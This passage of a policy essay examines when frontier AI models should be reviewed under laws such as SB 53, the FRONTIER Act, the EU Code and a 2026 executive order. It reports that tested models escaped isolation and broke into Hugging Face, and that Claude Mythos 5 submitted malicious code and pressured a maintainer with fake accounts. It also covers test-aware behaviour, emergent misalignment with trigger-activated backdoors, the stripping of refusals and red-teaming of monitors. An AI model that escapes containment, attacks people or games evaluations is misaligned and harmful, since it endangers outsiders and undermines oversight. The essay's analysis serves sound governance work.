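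A developer can pick a date for the start of internal use if it wants to, but it also sets the terms of the review and can change them. A law could require a review at this point without specifying every test, much as the FRONTIER Act largely leaves the details of risk assessment to each developer's framework.

OpenAI's experience earlier in the year shows why one review at the start is not enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. These staff saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused their access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

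A review before staff use would probably have relied on the same tests and missed the same failures. But because only some staff had access, OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly. A rule could follow this approach by requiring one review before a small group starts using the model and a second, informed by what they found, before wider use.

Harm can also occur before staff start using a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the Hugging Face incident happened during internal cybersecurity tests, in which models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target the company. A trigger tied to privileged tasks might not have applied, because the models were themselves being tested. Rules on containment during training and testing have to cover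 the period before staff use.

### What developers could report

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose. Charnock and colleagues propose a list, and the table gives a selection from it.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model is related to public ones; its scores on tests of research and coding skill; its share of the computing power used to run models internally |
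| Usage | The tasks staff give it; how long it works without human steering; what proportion of changes to frontier training systems an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and access controls; whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

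The most informative item may be the proportion of changes to the training system that an expert reviews. It shows how often a model could rewrite its successor's training code without anyone checking, whereas a high benchmark score shows only that the model is capable of rewriting it. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the best models may be close to the maximum score on some of them.

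The list would also give a regulator most of the numbers needed to apply the four definitions above. After a year or two of reports, officials could base the threshold for "extensively" on data rather than a guess.

### Burden, secrecy and verification

Researchers try out new checkpoints constantly, and a review before every trial would slow them badly. Kwon and Casper accept that a poorly chosen trigger could discourage useful experiments. A trigger based on privileged tasks avoids much of this problem, because a team can try a checkpoint in isolation without giving it real work. Developers have to assess a model before release anyway, so much of the review is work they would otherwise do later. Doing it earlier is still a burden for a company whose competitors are already using their latest models to speed up research.

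Regular reporting is less burdensome but may achieve less. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's quarterly summaries could become a formality, with companies filling in forms from which officials learn nothing. Brookings argues that regular reports give officials continuing oversight instead of a single check. The value of the reports depends largely on whether anybody reads them and can ask questions about them. The FRONTIER Act at least requires the Under Secretary to review each report.

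Companies also have good reasons for secrecy. For instance, disclosing how much of their computing power goes to internal work could reveal their research strategy to competitors. Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already share confidential information with their regulators.

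METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published version and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. This is better than having to trust Anthropic's judgement alone, though readers still have to trust METR's.

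The hardest objection to answer is that officials cannot check what they receive. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither law gives the state a way to verify the summaries. Public evidence is a poor substitute because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, public benchmarks cannot show how much a model is speeding up work inside the company.

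Outside reviewers have found problems. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed little risk from automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. One fault, in METR's view, was that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that, in a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A quarterly summary written by the company would probably omit such weaknesses, because the company would not know about them.

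Anthropic agreed to this scrutiny, but a company with more to hide might refuse. Kwon and Casper therefore suggest that officials could block a model's release until the developer shows that it followed the rules for internal use. This would be a serious threat to a company that wanted to sell the model, but it wouldn't deter one that planned to use the model only internally. For models that are never released, officials would depend on employees willing to report what they had seen.

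## Review before release to outside users

Most frontier AI laws require a model-specific review when a company releases a model to outsiders. Unlike internal use, a release has a clear date that outsiders can see. The model is also close to its final form by then, so evaluators can test the version people will use, with its tools and safeguards.

Enforcement is also easier, because anyone can check whether each model a company sells has a report on its website. But the review comes late, when staff may have used the model for months and customers may already expect it.

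### What developers must do before release

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, all require a report by the time of deployment. Much of the information the FRONTIER Act requires is ordinary product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. The items about danger are the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outsiders took part, and any other steps the developer took under its safety framework.

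Smaller developers could leave the part of the report about danger almost empty. The report needs to include only assessments the developer carried out under a safety framework, and the bill requires only large developers to have one. A start-up that spent $300 million on one frontier model, well below the $1 billion threshold, could arguably comply with a page of product details.

Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would weaken security, but they must explain each redaction and send the Commerce Department the full text. They may not knowingly make a false statement in the report, although the bill excuses one that was reasonable and made in good faith. No official has to approve the report before the launch.

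Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, a developer sends a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first, so customers may have the model before the AI Office has the full report.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the strictest condition of the group, because developers could not deploy a model without joining its testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Department would run the programme. But the bill does not require a good result, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a model that tested badly.

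| Law or bill | What the developer must do | When | Can officials stop the release at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Publish a report | By deployment | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report | By deployment | No, but the Commerce Secretary has a separate power over imminent catastrophic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Send a Model Report to the AI Office | By placement on the market, with a short extension | No, but the Commission has separate powers under the AI Act |
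| Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in federal testing | Before deployment | Only if the developer does not take part |

### Which release counts

A model often reaches testers first, then selected partners, then paying customers and the public. These dates can be months apart, and a law that refers only to "release" lets the developer choose which one counts.

The FRONTIER Act counts any third party's access to a model as deployment, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is developing or evaluating the model. It lets a developer delay publishing its report when the recipients have agreed to confidentiality for reasons of security or national security. The developer must still send the report to the Commerce Department by the time the recipients get access. The table applies these rules to imagined recipients.

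| Who gets the model | What they do with it | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Look for dangerous abilities | No |
| A contractor | Writes training tasks and tries the model on them | No |
| A bank bound to secrecy for security reasons | Searches its own software for flaws | Yes, but at first only to the Commerce Department |
| 200 companies in a free preview | Do their normal work and send back comments | Depends on the primary purpose |
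| Paying customers | Whatever the terms allow | Yes, in public |

The preview is the difficult case because the developer wants comments, which is a kind of evaluation, while the companies want to get work done. The bill does not specify how to decide which purpose is primary, and the developer, which makes the model available, will naturally describe the preview as a test. A better rule would depend on what the recipients do with the model. If they rely on its output in their own business, it can harm them and their customers just as it could after a formal launch.

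Related companies are another uncertain case, because the bill doesn't define "third party". It defines "affiliate", but for calculating a company's revenue and spending. The AI developer xAI is now part of SpaceX, for example, and it is unclear whether a rocket engineer who uses an unreleased xAI model counts as an outsider or as staff. Legislators could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

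The delay for confidential deployments is reasonable in principle. A public report on a model that is good at finding software flaws might tell attackers what to prepare for, and partners may need time to repair their systems. The drafters were probably thinking of cases like Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the delay has no time limit, so a developer could supply a few hundred confidential partners for years without publishing the report.

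### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 covers the period before partners get access to a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had earlier compared the oversight they planned to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new medicine off the market, but the final order gave nobody similar power over models.

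A draft from May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the White House scrapped that draft, and Trump signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June, after weeks of conflict among his staff. The article also describes the 90-day testing as mandatory, which appears to be a mistake, because Tech Policy Press found that both versions were voluntary and ruled out licensing. The two notable changes, according to BGR, are the shorter access period and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

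The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The director uses classified tests to determine whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while the model is in development. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

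The order's best feature is that it counts the 30 days back from the release to partners. Mythos Preview reached its partners on 7 April, so if the order had been in force, government testers could have had the model from 8 March. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, partners might have had the model before the government did. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* misses this difference because it describes the access as coming before public release.

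The wording has gaps, however. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only a few hours would still comply with the order. The 30 days are counted from the release to partners, so the period would not apply to a company that released its model directly to the public. And because the NSA tests only cyber abilities, a model that was dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not be covered.

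WilmerHale concludes that the government has no veto and that developers keep control of their release dates. That is true under the order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but the government has other powers. It used one of them, export controls, against two of Anthropic's models ten days after the order was signed.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, including the classified tests and a government-managed review period. WilmerHale expects parts of the order to appear in procurement standards and contracts, which would make it harder for federal suppliers to decline.

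### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. Days before the deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover, and whether it was truly voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House then announced it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

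The day after officials met large technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were large, while most open-source developers had been given no preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

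It makes sense to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. It is harder to see why the procedure should be secret. Unless it is published, outsiders have no standard for judging whether a company gave the government enough time or access, even when the company announces that it took part.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a separate accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These promises apply to a company year-round, so they set no date by which a particular model must be ready for inspection. The signatories acknowledged in the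 accord that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

### Proposals to block a release

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger bill. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar and describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Another idea was to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

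These terms have different triggers. The power to block applies at release, while the Secretary could demand proof at any time, provided officials knew the model existed. A duty to design safely has no set date and may be enforceable only after something has gone wrong.

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding government standards. In its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asked for models to be examined "both internally and externally" before deployment. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's AI safety talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

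Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain kinds of harm would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The thresholds for casualties and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act.

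These assessments would take place on a fixed schedule rather than being triggered by a release. If evaluators came every six months, a model launched a week after their visit could be in use for almost six months before they assessed it. Even a well-timed assessment might not stop a launch, because a company that planned to release a model within days could do so before the Department had written its petition and a judge had ruled.

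The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects to the draft because it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also criticises the lack of standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

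Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, given the export controls it faced in June. The draft would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model under the framework. But a judge can check for abuse without redoing the technical assessment from scratch, and the one-sided list of harms is hard to defend. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

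A company spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthropic promised to revise it after the criticism (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough.

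The most recent proposal has the earliest trigger. On 4 December 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The proposal would require independent safety testing before advanced systems are "used or deployed", and ban the most dangerous ones. Read plainly, "used" includes use by a company's own staff, so a developer could not avoid testing by delaying release. But testing a model also involves using it, so such a rule needs an exception for evaluation, as in the FRONTIER Act, or nobody could lawfully do the tests it requires.

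### When a test affects outsiders

An exception for evaluation rests on the assumption that a test affects only the people running it. That assumption failed in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

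The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Institute staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

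The maintainer had to deal with an unreleased frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, giving the model to the institute would not count as deployment. This exception is sensible, because a developer cannot publish test results before the model is tested, but it could come with conditions. A law could require testers to isolate a model from the internet when its safeguards are off or, if the test needs a live connection, to have somebody check the test environment beforehand.

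The bill does require developers to report a "critical safety incident", including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred. This duty might have covered the July test, but it would have applied only after the maintainer had received the code. It also falls on the developer, whereas the institute was running the model in that test.

### Delay, launch dates and what testers can find

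Suppose a company has yearly sales of $60 billion and expects a new model to raise them by 10%. Each day of delay then costs it about $16 million in revenue. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would cost about $230 million, the order's 30 days about $490 million, and the 90 days in the May draft about $1.5 billion.

Society loses less than this, because customers can keep using older models or buy from a competitor. Even on the company's own figures, 30 days of review would be worthwhile if it had a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster that would cost more than $49 billion. A serious pandemic would cost far more. But most releases probably carry much less risk, and nobody can estimate with much confidence how likely a review is to prevent a disaster.

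The same example shows a weakness in the FRONTIER Act's penalties. A developer that launched a model 30 days before publishing its report would owe at most $30 million for that violation, about a sixteenth of what it would have lost by waiting. The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction is therefore a more serious threat than the fine.

A planned launch date can also slant the review. In the whaling case, the Ninth Circuit thought the early contract had probably done this. Testers who find a problem three days before a launch will be under pressure to call it minor. Requiring a report only at deployment does little to prevent this, because the company can write it after deciding to launch.

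A fixed period helps because a company can plan for it more easily than for an open-ended power to block a release. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days. A company that allows for them can start the review before setting a launch date, and much of the waiting will overlap with its own final tests.

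It is less certain how much outside testers could find in 30 days. OpenAI took about two weeks to confirm Astra's "Critical" cyber rating, even though its staff already knew the model well and were investigating one suspected danger. Outside testers would start with less knowledge, and a full review would also have to cover biology and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, warns that measures for loss of control and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist.

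In replays of the British test, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave better when they recognise a test. A dangerous result is therefore stronger evidence than a clean one, and a reviewer should not treat 30 days without a dangerous result as proof that a model is safe.

The best version of this trigger would probably combine the order's timing with a legal duty. A developer would have to give testers at least 30 days with the model before any outsider used it for real work, and officials could extend the period only if the testers had found a specific danger. The developer would also have to finish its report before that first use, even if it published the report later for security reasons.

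## Review when outsiders can modify a model

A review before release examines the model its developer built. Some developers then let outsiders train the model further, either by opening a fine-tuning service or by publishing the weights, and the altered version may behave in ways no reviewer has seen. A law should treat opening a fine-tuning service and publishing the weights as separate events.

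### Fine-tuning services and open weights

In a typical fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants and the developer trains a separate version of the model on them. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) explains that the developer keeps the weights to protect its property and charges for both the training and later use of the tuned model. The developer can also screen the examples, test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and shut the service down. Screening can miss harmful training data that looks innocent, but the developer can still act on problems that testers find later.

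After the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, train it to stop refusing requests, and share the result. If a tester discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can only warn people about it. In the oil and gas lease cases, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the agency could still say no. By that test, a review must come before the weights are published.

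### How fine-tuning can change behaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

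The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code as well as the code itself. In another experiment, the bad behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a particular marker, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

A customer could cause this kind of change by accident, for instance by training a coding assistant on carelessly written code. The developer's review would still be accurate for the original model, but the customer would no longer be using that model.

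In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is broad but uneven across questions. They could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers, which gives reviewers some help. But none of the training schedules they tried clearly avoided the problem while teaching the narrow task equally well, so a developer probably can't make its fine-tuning service safe just by adjusting the training settings.

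Testing one tuned model is not enough if the customer keeps retraining it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that test results for one checkpoint do not describe the next version, and that the expected performance of a retrained system depends on the whole training recipe. For recipes like those in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing. Access to the model is therefore a bigger obstacle than computing time, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service already has it.

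### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further in each field, and kept the altered versions private.

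One biology test shows why a review of the unmodified model could mislead. The released model scored zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the hostile training, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. The gain came partly from the model no longer refusing and partly from greater ability. The altered model still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

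OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that it had rated below the "High" danger level in its safety policy. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, and no model could break into the simulated company networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

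This is a much better test than counting how often a released model refuses, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their training data were fairly small, and a real attacker might use better tools. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models used for comparison, so they probably understated what those models could do.

The result applies only to gpt-oss. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities, one level above High, so publishing the weights of a model like Astra would be a very different decision.

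### A fresh report under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would also require a report for a substantial modification, which it defines as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples include enabling a new fine-tuning capability and releasing a model weight. A developer could therefore have to file a new report on a model it had sold unaltered for a year.

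Suppose a company starts selling access to a model in January, lets customers fine-tune it in June and publishes the weights in December. It would owe a report in January and probably others in June and December. The later reports would have to describe the change and give the results of any risk assessment the company made under its safety framework.

The two later reports are probable but not certain, because the definition is partly circular. A change counts if it makes an assessment necessary, and the developer first judges whether it does. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, which could remove the uncertainty by stating that publishing weights always counts.

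The bill would not require the company to publish its December report before releasing the weights, and nobody could correct a mistake after the release. The bill also does not explicitly require the developer to test hostile modifications of the model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm from deployment, which arguably includes harm from such modifications, but a drafter could easily make this explicit.

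### Who answers for the modified model

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model is the company legally responsible for it. The act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat an outside modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

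For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the calculation is:

1/3 × (3 × 10^25) = 10^25

A firm that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the model would become a provider, while one that used 5 × 10^24 would not. If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the act's 10^25 threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The firm that used 5 × 10^24 would then be a provider, only because the original developer had kept its training compute secret.

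A modifier that becomes a new provider must document its own changes and training data, but not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the altered model and reduce its risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the documentation when explaining the limits on a modifier's duties, so a firm that relied on that passage could badly underestimate its obligations. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

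The European Commission notes in a footnote that control of the weights could be an important factor in deciding who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service. The original developer might then be responsible for the customer's version, whereas a firm that downloaded the weights would be responsible for its own. This division is sensible because whoever holds the weights can test the altered model and switch it off.

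Firms below the one-third line usually have no duties as model providers. They may have other duties if they substantially modify a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, because the act then treats them as that system's provider. The original provider must tell them about known limitations where relevant. But *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that the act's unclear definition of a model makes it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar criticism, that the act largely leaves open who is responsible for harm after deployment.

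The FRONTIER Act is ambiguous in a different way. Like SB 53, it adds later fine-tuning to the compute of the original run. Under a literal reading, a student who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model on a single chip would have trained a model above 10^26 operations and owe a report before sharing it. Under a narrower reading, the bill covers only a company that used that much compute itself. Congress should choose one, since the literal reading would burden thousands of harmless projects and the narrower one would exempt nearly everyone who modifies a model.

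The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would extend automatically to fine-tuned versions of a suspended model. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so the orders would probably not bind an unrelated person who had downloaded the weights a year earlier. That person might also be impossible to find.

### Why a cheap change can matter more

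The table applies the one-third test to three imagined modifications of the same 3 × 10^25-operation model. As before, it assumes that each chip costs $2 an hour and averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The last row also assumes that the model has 200 billion weights, each example has 500 word fragments, and each fragment takes six operations per weight.

| Modification | Operations used | Above a third? | Likely effect on severe risk |
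|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a huge collection of text in new languages | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Small |
| Hostile training by a group with $9 million | 6.5 × 10^24 | No, unless the original figure is unknown | Possibly large |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | 3.6 × 10^18 | No | Hard to predict |

Only the language project is clearly above the line, although it is probably the least dangerous. The small fine-tuning job falls below the line by a factor of nearly three million, yet Betley and colleagues changed a model's behaviour broadly with a dataset of that size. Removing refusals can also take little compute, because the model already has the knowledge and the training only has to stop it from refusing.

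The European Commission has fair reasons for using compute to decide who writes the documentation, but they do not make compute a good measure of danger. Training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. A modifier that uses a lot of compute has also probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and documentation. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold and expects more to do so later.

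*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model. It also notes that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a separate threshold for further training of a model it already covered. But any practical threshold low enough to include the 6,000-example job would also include almost every customer of a fine-tuning service.

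The original developer is better placed to deal with these low-compute changes. The Commission's reasoning supports this, because it shifts duties to the modifier above the threshold partly on the ground that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the new risks. The original developer can often foresee the risks of changes below the threshold, since anyone who publishes weights knows that somebody will try to remove the model's refusals.

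### Keeping open release possible

Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internal activity, as Zhang and colleagues did, without its developer's permission. They also help competition, because a small firm can adapt an open model and run it wherever computing is cheapest. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patient records there. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties for reasons like these, unless the models pose systemic risk.

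Requiring a full review of every modified version would remove much of this value. Casper and colleagues observe that models separated only by a little fine-tuning often behave similarly, so reviewing each one may be redundant. They suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead.

One worst-case review by the original developer would fit this approach. Before publishing the weights, the developer would test what a capable attacker could modify the model to do, and firms that later made ordinary changes would not have to repeat the work. OpenAI has endorsed the principle that assessments of open releases should cover feasible hostile modifications. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a test costing a few million. Outside testers should check the work, because the developer wants to publish the model.

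The review would also have to account for future attackers. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attack that costs $8 million today will cost $2 million in four years, and the weights will still be available. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by first letting users run and fine-tune the model on its own servers, then publishing the weights only after several months of use.

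Removing dangerous material from the training data is another possible safeguard, but the evidence from gpt-oss is discouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets in gpt-oss's main training run. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

Developers also have to decide what to compare a new release with. OpenAI gave extra weight to marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already download. This avoids blocking a model that gives attackers nothing new. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a High or Critical level. A worst-case review therefore also needs an absolute limit, above which a developer may not publish the weights even if a rival has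 already released something almost as dangerous.

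## How much an update must change to need a new review

A developer that hosts a model may change it every few weeks, so its release report can soon describe a system that customers no longer use. Some further review is therefore needed, but a full review of every change would be unworkable. Courts applying NEPA face the same problem with dams and land plans. They ask whether the new facts are significant and whether the agency has any action left to take.

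### Supplemental statements under NEPA

The duty to prepare supplemental environmental impact statements now rests mainly on the Supreme Court's decision in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). NEPA does not mention these statements, and the Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn its rules that did.

By 1980, the Army Corps of Engineers had finished an environmental impact statement and one supplement for its dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. Opponents then found two newer documents. A memo by state biologists suggested that the dam would harm downstream fish more than the Corps expected, and a federal soil survey suggested that the water would be muddier. The dam was about a third built when the Supreme Court heard the case.

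Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if major federal action remains and new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent the agency has not already considered. An agency need not do this for every new study, because it would then be "always awaiting updated information". The Army Corps of Engineers won because it had asked experts to examine the new documents and had given reasons for thinking they changed little.

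*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned the second half of this rule. The Bureau of Land Management had approved plans for managing federal land in Utah, and off-road vehicle use there later grew. The Alliance argued that the Bureau should consider whether it needed a supplemental statement. Justice Antonin Scalia, also writing for a unanimous Court, held that the federal action was the approval of a plan, which was already complete. The Bureau would need a further review only if it amended or revised the plan.

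The two results depend on how the court defines the action. Building a dam takes years, but the approval of a plan is complete once it is signed, even if people then drive across the land for decades.

### Whether a hosted model is ever finished

A developer could argue from *Norton* that release is the action and that everything afterwards is just customers using the product. That argument fits published weights, because the developer has nothing left to decide about downloaded copies. But a developer can still retrain, restrict or switch off a hosted model, so the argument fits it poorly. While the developer keeps making changes, a hosted model resembles the half-built dam in *Marsh*.

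The harder case is a hosted model that the developer has stopped changing. In *Upper Snake River Chapter of Trout Unlimited v. Hodel* (1990), the Ninth Circuit held that the operators of a federal dam in Idaho did not need an environmental impact statement to cut the flow of water during a drought, because adjusting the flow was part of the dam's routine operation. By this reasoning, answering customers' questions with the same model would not count as a new action.

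That would be a bad result for AI, because much of what people learn about a model comes after its release. Suppose an outside researcher finds in March that a model released in January can help design a pathogen. The January report is now wrong, even though the model is the same. Under *Marsh*, new information can make a review due even if the project has not changed, and the same should be true under an AI law for as long as the developer hosts the model. Most current laws and bills cover only changes to the model or to how the developer offers it.

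### What the laws count as a substantial modification

California's SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions but do not have to publish any criteria.

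A large developer must comply with its own framework, so its criteria bind it, but it can rewrite them. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. By then, it may already have released an update that would have needed a new review under the old criteria.

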